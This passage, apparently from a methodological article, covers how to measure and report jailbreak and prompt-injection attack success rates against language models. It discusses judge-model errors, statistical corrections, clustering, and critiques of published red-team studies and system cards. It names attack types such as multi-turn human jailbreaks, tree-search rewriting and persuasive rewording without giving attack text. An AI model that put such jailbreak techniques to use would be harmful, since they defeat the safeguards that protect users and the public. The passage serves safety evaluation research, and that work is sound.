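| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The comparison is misleading even though the judge is equally accurate on both systems, because its mistakes on System A are mostly missed attacks and its mistakes on System B are mostly false alarms. Collecting more data makes the false conclusion look more certain. With 1,000 independent attempts on each system, a typical 95% interval for the difference would run from about 10 to 18 points.

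The error rates of real judges differ across systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, giving 64% and 36%. Error rates can also vary by subject. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automatic scoring against 600 human labels and found 89% agreement, but the scoring missed 33% of the successful attacks on biology and only 11% of those on cybersecurity. If both subjects had a true success rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 2%, the expected measured success rates would be 15% and 19%.

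False positives accumulate over repeated tries. Suppose a model never complies and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently each time. The reported success rate would be 39% within 50 tries and 98% within 392. A false positive rate of 3.5% would be enough to produce the 83% success rate reported for repeated, unaltered requests within 50 tries. The judge's mistakes on the same prompt tend to be similar, so the real effect is probably smaller, but a judge's accuracy on single responses is still a poor guide to the accuracy of a best-of-50 rate.

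*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. The labelers found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate used heavy resampling. It fell to last place when the authors multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful.

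That correction suits a study that stops at the first flagged response. If a prompt has several flagged responses, at least one is more likely to be real, so the authors recommend collecting more than one.

The title overstates how bad judges are in general. The test excluded every response that the first judge had labeled safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to score. On a balanced sample of the remaining responses, the accuracy of four other judges was often close to 50%. The results describe difficult cases, so they can't be used as the TPR or FPR for a whole study. They are still relevant to attacks that search for a flagged response, because those attacks collect exactly these cases. Averaging the judges did not solve the problem, since they often made the same mistakes.

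### Reversing the judge's errors

If the TPR and FPR are known, solving the equation for *α* gives the inverse correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*α* = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System A this is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.50, and for System B it is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the formula for judge-scored results. The analyst has to estimate both error rates from human-scored responses. The judge must also do better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

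The correction is least reliable when attacks rarely succeed. If the true rate is 1%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 2%, the judge will flag about 2.9% of responses, and more than two thirds of those flags will be false. If the judge flags four of 200 responses that people scored as harmless, the Wilson interval for the FPR runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. Putting those limits into the formula gives estimates of the true rate of 2.4% and −2.5%. When the true rate is 50%, the same FPR interval gives estimates between 48% and 51%.

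An error in the FPR shifts the estimate of *α* by about (1 − *α*)/(TPR − FPR) times the size of the error. For a rare outcome and a good judge, an error of one percentage point in the FPR therefore shifts *α* by slightly more than one point, which is as large as the rate itself. Scoring more attempts with the judge doesn't reduce this error, because the uncertainty comes from the human-scored responses.

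Medical researchers faced this problem in 2020, when a Stanford team tested people in Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) notes that 1.5% of the sample tested positive and that critics worried about false positives. A false positive rate of 1.5% could have explained every positive test.

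Estimating the error rates once and using them for every system can also mislead. If an analyst applied the average error rates, a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%, to Systems A and B, the corrected rates would be 38% and 62%, widening a false gap of 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data, where judges scored answers to multiple-choice questions. On biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the judge could barely tell the better model's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by only 0.09 for that model, compared with 0.38 for the other.

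| Method | Estimated difference (truth: 4.8 points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inverse correction, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inverse correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered correction | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction favored the wrong model with high confidence, which was worse than making no correction. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The prediction-powered method identified the better model, but its interval excluded the true value. When the judge is this inaccurate, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a better formula.

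### Prediction-powered correction

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human scores and uses the judge only to make them more precise. In its simplest form, the estimate is

human rate in the subset + *λ* × (judge's rate in all responses − judge's rate in the subset)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 1,000 responses. People score a random 100 of them and call 9% harmful, while the judge flags 13% of the same 100. The judge's rate is one percentage point higher on the subset than on the whole set, so with *λ* = 1 the estimate moves from 9% down to 8%. The method chooses *λ* from the data and sets it near zero when the judge's scores have little to do with the human ones. It never divides by the difference between the TPR and FPR, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but not wildly unstable.

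Arawjo builds this correction into evalstats and shows that it can be needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one simulated case, the judge and people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Tests on the raw judge scores still found a difference that didn't exist about 37% of the time.

The gain depends on *ρ*², here the squared correlation between judge and human scores. If people score *m* of *N* responses, the effective number of human scores is

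*m* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *m*/*N*))

By this formula, a good judge helps much less when success is rare. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, *ρ*² is 0.78 at a true rate of 50%, so 100 human scores out of 1,000 responses are as informative as about 335 without the judge. At a true rate of 1%, *ρ*² falls to 0.27 and the 100 scores are only as informative as 133. At that rate, a random sample of 100 responses would also contain no successful attacks 37% of the time. Arawjo advises at least 30 human scores per condition, which is sensible for common outcomes but far too few for a well-defended model.

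### Judge errors inside a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model can treat the true outcome as an unknown that the judge reports imperfectly. Let *y* be 1 if a response is really harmful and *w* be 1 if the judge flags it. For target model *j*,

*y* ~ Bernoulli(*p*)

*w* ~ Bernoulli(TPRⱼ) if *y* = 1

*w* ~ Bernoulli(FPRⱼ) if *y* = 0

where a Bernoulli draw is 1 with the stated probability and 0 otherwise. The logit of *p* has the usual varying effects for prompts, attack families and target models. When people have scored a response, both *y* and *w* are known, and the response provides information about the judge as well as about the attack. When they haven't, only *w* is known, and its probability of being 1 is TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*), the same expression as before. Fitting everything together carries the uncertainty about the judge into every success rate.

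The statistical model can also include varying effects for the error rates, so that it partially pools the judge's FPR across target models. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) uses this structure for medical tests whose accuracy varies between studies. With two or three target models, the prior for that variation again matters a good deal.

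Unlike the inverse correction, the model can't return a negative rate. In the example with a true rate of 1% and four false positives in 200, a flat prior on the true rate gives a 95% credible interval from about 0.1% to 2.4%, if the TPR is known and the judge has scored a very large number of attempts. The data still can't distinguish a rate near zero from one above 2%.

Without the judge part of the model, partial pooling would make some estimates worse. In the example with six attack families, suppose the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. Family A never succeeds, but the judge would score it at about 10%, and the overall average would rise from 20% to 26%. Pooling with a *κ* of 2.4 would then raise Family A's estimate to about 12%, further from its true rate of zero. This happens because the model cannot separate the judge's errors from the other things the families have in common.

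Human scores make the correction possible. Without them, if a judge flags 20% of responses, the data fit a true rate of 20% with a perfect judge just as well as a true rate of zero with an FPR of 20%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tries to replace human scores with repeated judgements of the same item, assuming that the TPR exceeds the FPR. This assumption allows for very lenient judges, including one in the paper with an FPR of 79%, for which a majority vote would fail. But repeated judgements can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time, such as counting a certain kind of refusal as compliance.

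The choice of responses for human scoring affects the methods differently. Oversampling flagged responses, which is appealing when attacks rarely succeed, can bias a direct count of the judge's TPR and FPR. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them along with 45 of the 900 harmless ones, for a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. If people score 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, a direct count within that sample gives a TPR of about 98% and an FPR of about 25%.

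With these figures, the inverse correction would give a negative success rate. The prediction-powered correction in evalstats also assumes that the scored responses are a random subset. The hierarchical model can use the uneven sample, provided that the choice of which responses to score depended only on the judge's verdict and the unscored responses stay in the analysis.

The model can also handle repeated tries, whereas evalstats can't yet combine its judge correction with repeated runs. In every posterior draw, the analyst uses each prompt's corrected *p* to calculate the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If the judge tends to make the same mistake on every response to a prompt, the false positive rate (FPR) also needs a prompt effect, and estimating that effect requires several human-scored responses per prompt.

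The human scores may contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that the judge's TPR and FPR then describe agreement with the human scorers rather than with the truth. The analyst can correct for this if they know the human error rates and if, for a given true outcome, the humans and the judge err independently. Independence is hard to defend when a confident but useless answer fools both. For contested harms, disagreement between human raters makes the true outcome itself unclear.

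### Requests that break no policy

An attack success rate is misleading if it counts harmless answers as successes, even if the judge identifies compliance perfectly. The 160 requests that Chu and colleagues used were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. But in the adult content category, Chouldechova and colleagues found requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Answering these would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. In some categories, 80% to 94% of the unaltered requests succeeded at the first attempt, which suggests that the models detected nothing to refuse.

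They then checked all ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce the policy. If a model answered all ten requests, the reported success rate would be 100%, although only one answer would clearly break the policy.

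Comparisons between categories have a related weakness because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A higher success rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult content requests were milder.

Pooling reduces the noise in an estimate, but it can't remove a bias that all the scores share or make two different quantities comparable. A hierarchical model fitted to the ten political requests would give a steadier estimate of how readily each system discusses campaigning, but not of how often it breaks the policy. Human scoring wouldn't help if the scorers checked only for compliance. In the first example, treating the rates of 0.89 and 0.31 as two groups would pull them toward each other, and the pooled values wouldn't describe the success rate for either one try or 392 tries.

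Researchers can sometimes recalculate a rate afterwards, but only if they kept every response and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the published logs were not detailed enough.

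## What published studies report and what a full report needs

Readers of a red-team study seldom see its raw records, so they can recalculate only what the published numbers allow. Four studies with very different designs show how much this varies. They are not a sample of the field, so readers can't use them to estimate how common any omission is.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, used experienced people to attack four defended versions of a small Llama model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* reports attacks by 22 models on 29 targets. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe a test that Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, ran on six models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language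 Models*, ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models.

| Study | Base prompts | What counts as one attempt | Attackers | Scoring | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 240 per defence | Up to three people in turn, 30 minutes each | At least six people per defence | Red-teamer, reviewer and GPT-4o must all agree | Exact binomial intervals that ignore differences among red-teamers |
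| *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* | 50 | Best of up to 25 tries, then best of up to four attacks | 22 models | One judge model | Bootstrap bands around fitted curves |
| Oathout and colleagues | 1,849 | One prompt | Human prompt writers | One judge model | None given with the rates |
| Franco | 7,826 | One complete run of an attack | Two models, in different rounds | At least four of five judge models | None given with the rates |

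All four report an attack success rate, but no two of them use the same definition of an attempt.

### 537 jailbreaks without a denominator

Li and colleagues released Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a dataset of the 537 successful conversations that remained after they removed sensitive material. These conversations contain 2,912 prompts, about five each. The researchers calculated success rates from 240 harmful requests per defence, not from either of those totals. People succeeded on between 52% and 88% of the requests, depending on the defence. On the three defences where the researchers ran six automated attacks, at least one attack succeeded on between 8% and 68% of the requests.

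For the defence with the 52% rate, the exact interval runs from about 45% to 58%. This interval assumes that the 240 results are independent, although as few as six people may have produced them. If six people each handled 40 requests and the correlation within a person's results was only 0.05, the design effect would be about 3 and the margin would grow from 6 to 11 points, before any correction for having so few people. The human attackers' lead over automated attacks on that defence is 43 points, which is still well above the wider margin.

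The ranking of the defences is less certain because the red-teamers were still learning during the study. One of them found a trick that worked perfectly on one defence but had not yet thought of it when attacking another. Part of the difference between defences may therefore come from the order in which the red-teamers attacked them.

The automated success rates may be too low. GPT-4o screened the responses, and people checked the ones it flagged. They also read 100 random responses that it had passed as harmless and found no successes, but by the rule of three, up to 3% of the passed responses could still have been successes. The published rates imply about 3,700 passed responses, so the screen may have missed as many as 110 successes, compared with the 464 that people confirmed. On the two strongest defences, the true automated rates could be more than twice those reported. Human attackers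 would still be well ahead if the missed successes were spread evenly.

Li and colleagues also recorded the main tactic behind each success. Against a defence called RR, 40 of the 124 successes were direct requests. But nobody published how many direct requests failed, so we can't calculate the tactic's success rate. A hierarchical model of tactics would also need the number of failures for each tactic.

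### 600 pairs and 50 prompts

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends* tested all 600 attacker–target pairs on the same 50 requests, the first 50 in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Adding more pairs would give more information about attackers and targets, but none about other requests.

For a single pair, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 7 points. The study keeps the highest rate among the attacks it ran on that pair, which biases the result upward. If four attacks each had a true rate of 50% and their results were independent, the highest observed rate would average about 57%. The real bias is probably smaller, because the attacks share their requests. The shaded bands around the curves come from resampling each target's data points, so they appear to show how a curve might change with different attackers, not with different requests.

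The study's layout suits a hierarchical model very well. Its 22 attackers, 29 targets and 50 requests are largely crossed, and there are enough of each to estimate reasonably well how much results vary between attackers, between targets and between requests. Few red-team studies have this many of any of the three.

### Scale's 44%

In September 2026, Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in orientation and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

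If the prompts were independent, the interval around 44% would be about 42% to 46%. If the 20 tactics are the clusters and the correlation within a tactic is 0.05, the interval widens to roughly 38% to 50%. Either way, the open-weight model did far worse on these prompts than the closed ones, and showing this hardly requires a hierarchical model. The order of the two best models is less certain, because a rate under 1% means 18 violations or fewer, and a judge that wrongly flags one response in 200 would add about nine.

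The 44% also combines findings of very different severity. Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring what the user asked for separately from how much the response helped, and scoring the request before reading the response. Under their rules, the same working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. A success rate for each severity level would be more useful than the overall rate.

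### System cards

System cards are documents developers publish about a model's abilities and safety. The success rates they report are often the most current available, but a percentage taken from a card can mean several things.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large would be clear at almost any realistic sample size. The 8.5% of requests that Astra does not refuse is harder to interpret, because the precision of that estimate depends on the sample size. Its 95% interval would be 5% to 13% with 200 independent requests and 7% to 10% with 2,000. The interval would be wider if many of the requests were variations on a few jailbreaks.

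The source of the requests also matters. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes both regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and new automated red teaming. A success rate on weaknesses the developer has already tried to repair shouldn't be pooled with a rate on new attacks. OpenAI also compares the two models on challenging requests from real use and human red teaming. If someone chose these requests because the older model had failed on them, that choice alone would make the older model look worse.

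Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports, from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a 0.41% success rate for adaptive prompt injection in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. That is an average of 0.82 successes per scenario. This average could mean that every attempt succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios and none did in the rest, or, at the other extreme, that exactly one attempt succeeded in 82% of scenarios. A developer would respond very differently to those two results, so a card should also give the share of scenarios with at least one success.

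Several model generations ago, VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed about prompt injection. It praised Anthropic for giving success rates for four kinds of agent. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 had benchmark scores, but no rates by kind of agent or number of attempts. The original GPT-5 card described more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers. Reporting hours shows how much effort went into testing, but it can't replace reporting the number of attempts.

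A success rate also describes the whole system tested, including its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A cyber success rate measured on one could be badly wrong for the other.

### Rewording one conclusion

Franco publishes enough counts to redo the main comparison. The study covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and tests three models with two attacks. In the first, tree search, an attacking model rewrites the request repeatedly and keeps the most promising versions. The second is a single persuasive rewording. Counting both attacks, the success rates were 2.7% for Claude Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Franco concludes that Fable 5 is the most robust and Fable 5.1 the least.

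Each rate is calculated from 15,652 runs, so the ordinary confidence intervals are very narrow. The number of successes in each harm category allows a rougher test that treats the ten categories as clusters and uses a *t* multiplier with nine degrees of freedom.

| Difference in success rate | Estimate | 95% interval, independent runs | 95% interval, clustered by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 minus Fable 5 | 5.5 points | 5.0 to 6.0 | 2.6 to 8.3 |
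| Opus 4.8 minus Fable 5 | 3.0 points | 2.6 to 3.5 | 0.7 to 5.4 |
| Fable 5.1 minus Opus 4.8 | 2.4 points | 1.9 to 3.0 | −1.4 to 6.3 |

The ten categories are a fixed list, not a random sample, so the last column is only a rough guide to whether the order would hold for a different mix of harms. The order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 might change. Opus 4.8 did much worse on cybersecurity (9.2% against 1.2%) and child safety (10.8% against 5.0%), while Fable 5.1 did worse on most of the other categories. A company that cares mainly about cybersecurity and child safety should prefer Fable 5.1.

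The order of these two models also depends on the attack. Their rates under tree search were 8.5% and 8.8%, a difference that chance could easily produce even if every run were independent. Nearly all of the gap between them comes from the persuasive rewording, where the rates were 3.0% and 7.6%. Two attacks are far too few to tell which model would better resist a third.

The ranking of models also depends on how the judges' votes are counted. Franco counts an attack as a success when at least four of five judge models agree. One judge confirmed only 20% of the cases it saw, while the others confirmed 58% to 67%, so the rule often requires all four others to agree. When one or two votes are enough, Opus 4.8 becomes the weakest model by a small margin, but Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate under every rule.

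Finally, Franco attacked Fable 5.1 in a later round with a different attacking model. Franco argues that this can't explain the whole gap with Fable 5, partly because the gap under tree search disappears when unanswered prompts are left out. But the paper's table still shows 12.1% against 9.7% without them, and those rates come from different prompts because each model left different ones unanswered. The argument about persuasion is stronger, because the rate under persuasion rose from 0.4% to 7.6%, a large increase to attribute to a change of attacker.

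A conclusion with the uncertainty included could read:

> Of the three models, Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate under these two attacks, whichever panel rule we used. Its rate was 5.5 points below Fable 5.1's (2.6 to 8.3 if we treat harm categories as a sample), although part of this gap may come from the change of attacker. We can't rank Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 overall. Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable to persuasion and Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity and child safety, while tree search succeeded about equally often against both.

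### What the percentages leave out

These tables are unusually complete, but they don't show how many requests at least one of the two attacks could break. For Fable 5.1, tree search succeeded on 685 requests and persuasion on 597. The share of breakable requests is therefore between 9.4%, if the two sets overlap as much as the category counts allow, and 16.4%, if they don't overlap at all. For Opus 4.8, the range is 8.5% to 11.5%. Because the two models' ranges overlap, we can't tell from the published counts which model has more breakable requests.

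The same gap prevents a paired comparison of the models. The interval for their difference depends on how many requests succeeded against one model but not the other, and the totals don't include that number. Readers also can't tell how consistent the results are across repeated runs, because each attack was run only once per request.

The number of missed successes is also unknown, because the panel saw only responses that a first scorer had flagged. Tree search on Fable 5.1 used a different model as the first scorer, and the panel confirmed 94% of the responses it flagged, compared with 54% to 60% for the other two models. The higher confirmation rate may mean that this scorer was stricter and missed more successes, which would make the tree-search rate for Fable 5.1 too low relative to the others.

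### What to add to a study

A small pilot is the best guide to where the next attempts should go. Suppose a pilot for the six-family study splits the variance of a single score into 0.03 between families, 0.05 between prompts in a family and 0.08 between attempts at the same prompt. These invented figures add up to 0.16, the total variance at a success rate of 20%. With *F* families, *P* prompts in each and *K* attempts at each prompt, the variance of the overall rate is

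0.03/*F* + 0.05/(*FP*) + 0.08/(*FPK*)

For conclusions about only the tested families, the first term drops out. The table shows what 120 more attempts would buy.

| Design | Standard error, these six families | Standard error, families of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 6 families, 20 prompts each, 1 attempt | 3.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Second attempt at every prompt | 2.7 points | 7.6 points |
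| 20 new prompts in every family | 2.3 points | 7.4 points |
| 6 new families with 20 prompts each | Not applicable | 5.5 points |

Only adding new families of techniques helps much with general claims about techniques. For claims about a fixed list of techniques, adding new prompts helps most. Repeating prompts is the least useful way to make an average more precise, unless new prompts are expensive, but a study needs some repeats to estimate success within *k* tries or to find prompts that work only occasionally.

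If a new prompt costs *c* times as much as another attempt at an old one, and *ρ* is the share of variance between prompts, the most efficient number of attempts per prompt is

*K* = √( *c*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* )

This gives about seven attempts when *c* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.3, and about three if *ρ* is instead 0.74, as in Qiu's mathematics templates. When an attempt costs as much as a prompt, one or two attempts are enough.

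When the same few people score everything, raters are the first source of variance to consider. If three raters differ in strictness with a variance of 0.01, they add 0.0033 to the variance of the overall rate, about three times as much as the prompts and attempts in the original design combined. The studies of human raters showed that more scores from the same three people can't reduce this added variance.

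Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues more strongly for repeated trials. The NIST draft treats the number of trials per test item mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times with 14 models, want repeats to be a basic requirement. Repeats can distinguish a model that fails on a fixed set of tasks, which the developer can repair, from one with the same average that fails on different tasks each time. This is a good reason to use repeats for measuring consistency, but they don't replace new prompts.

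### Using earlier data

Earlier rounds are most useful for estimating how much prompts, families and raters vary. They are less reliable for estimating the success rate, because the developer has usually changed the model since then, often in response to those attacks. An analyst can still use old rates by counting each earlier attempt as a fraction of a new one, such as a tenth, and reporting the result with and without the old data. Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks collects only successful attacks, so it is a source of attacks to try but can't provide a prior for how often they work.

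When anything besides the target changes between rounds, the team should repeat part of the old round under the new conditions. Franco notes that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle how much of the difference in results comes from the attacker. A random sample of 500 requests with the persuasive attack would probably be enough, since about two should succeed if the new attacker is no stronger and about 38 if it explains the entire difference.

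### Which records to keep

Franco could recalculate every success rate under five panel rules because the study had kept each judge's verdict. For most later questions, a team needs one row per attempt with:

- identifiers for the base prompt, attack family, attacker, target and conversation
- the target's version, settings and safeguards
- the number of the try and the rule for stopping, including attempts that crashed or got no answer
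- every rater's and judge's separate verdict, with any score before the cut-off
- the reason the prompt entered the test, and a list of the techniques that the team considered and dropped.

The team should also keep the full text of prompts and responses, although it may not be able to publish it. Li and colleagues removed the models' responses and anything sensitive or subject to export controls. But a table of coded identifiers and verdicts contains no dangerous instructions and is enough to refit nearly every model in the preceding sections. Readers can also use it to resolve inconsistencies. Franco's text, for example, mentions 477 successful tree searches against Fable 5, while the tables list 393.

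When the Princeton researchers checked full records of customer-service agents against a list of rules, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The final scores would not have revealed these violations, which is another reason the researchers support publishing transcripts.

### What to state about the analysis

A good statement of the estimand names, in one sentence, the system with its safeguards, the population of prompts and attacks, the weight each gets, the number of tries and the scoring rule. For example, "the share of requests like these that a single persuasive rewording would break, with every harm category weighted equally" is a usable estimand, unlike "how safe the model is."

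Readers also need the raw counts for each family, the prior for each standard deviation, and the estimated standard deviations with their intervals. Translating the priors into percentages helps, because few readers can judge a scale of 0.1 in logits.

The sensitivity checks should target whatever could plausibly reverse the conclusion. It takes little effort to halve and double the prior scale, leave out one family at a time, and change the judge's cut-off and the weights. If the ranking of two models changes in any of these checks, that result should appear in the summary, not just in an appendix.

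### Two sets of recommendations

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for comparing success rates:

1. Define what the study measures, for example with a threat model.
2. Choose estimands that are meaningful to compare.
3. Check that complying with each prompt really would be undesirable.
4. Report the judge's performance separately for each target and attack method.

NIST asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating benchmark or generalised accuracy, to use an explicit statistical model and to disclose its assumptions. It presents mixed models as one promising approach, partly because they offer some ways to check those assumptions and can reveal problems in a test's design.

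Chouldechova et al. and NIST both want the estimand stated before the analysis. Chouldechova et al. focus mainly on bias, and they say that intervals and significance tests aren't enough for a meaningful comparison. Their recommendations include statistical corrections for unequal judge errors but no procedure for clustered attempts. NIST focuses mainly on estimating uncertainty correctly. It writes about benchmarks, where questions have answer keys and nobody is searching for a weakness, so it offers little on attackers or disputed definitions of harm.

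A red team should follow Chouldechova and colleagues first, because a precise estimate of the wrong quantity is harmful if people act on it. But a study could follow all four of their recommendations and still report an interval several times too narrow. Franco's study shows why it matters both to measure the right quantity and to report its uncertainty. It uses one panel for every target, which removes one source of unfairness, but without a human check for each target we don't know whether the panel makes the same errors on all three. Without intervals, the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also looks settled when it may not be.

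### Reporting a safety threshold

A developer may decide not to release a system if more than 5% of attacks succeed. Suppose 4 of 200 test prompts succeed, or 2%. The observed rate is below the limit, but the decision should depend on the probability that the true rate is above it. With a flat prior and independent prompts, the posterior is Beta(5, 197), which gives a probability of 2.6%.

If clustering halves the effective sample size, the data carry about as much information as two successes in 100 prompts. The posterior is then roughly Beta(3, 99), and the probability rises to 11% even though the observed rate is still 2%.

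Whether 11% is acceptable depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes, releasing an unsafe system and holding back a safe one. Holding back has the lower expected cost when the probability of exceeding the limit is greater than

cost of a needless delay / (cost of a needless delay + cost of an unsafe release)

If an unsafe release is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, this cut-off is 1/21, or 4.8%. The release would then pass under the analysis that ignored clustering but fail under the one that allowed for it. If the ratio is only five to one, the cut-off is 17% and the release would pass under both. There is no special reason to use the familiar 5% significance level here. The ratio is a value judgement, and a developer who gains from an early release while others bear the harm has a reason to set it too low. It should therefore be fixed and published before the results come in.

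Holding back the release can also mean testing more. If another 200 prompts gave the same results with the same degree of clustering, the probability would fall back to 2.6%, and the release could go ahead even at a ratio of 20 to one.

A single limit treats a rate of 5.1% the same as one of 50%. If harm grows with the rate, the analyst can instead calculate the expected harm across the posterior draws. The limit should also depend on the kind of harm. Researchers at Princeton University point to aviation, where systems must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be. The analyst also has to state whether the limit applies to the average or to every attack family, since an average of 2% can include a family that succeeds half the time.

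In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Greater uncertainty should raise the rating, but Anthropic doesn't quantify it, so readers can't tell how much more would lead to the next rating.

### When a simple percentage is enough

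Many studies don't need a hierarchical model. A percentage with a confidence interval that accounts for clustering is enough when the aim is to estimate one overall rate or the difference between two systems, the study has several dozen clusters of similar size, and successes are neither very rare nor nearly universal. In Qiu's tests, resampling whole templates worked well with 50 clusters and poorly with ten. For a fixed list of prompts with one attempt each, even the ordinary interval is usually safe, since it tends to be too wide.

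A hierarchical model is useful when the study needs estimates for individual families with few attempts each, predictions for new families, forecasts for more attempts, or a correction for judge errors that vary between targets. With only three or four families, the model will depend heavily on its priors, and it is more honest to list the families separately and make no claim about techniques in general. If no attack succeeds, as in the 720 runs against Claude Code, it is most useful to report two upper bounds on the success rate, one treating the runs as independent and the other treating the scenarios as independent.
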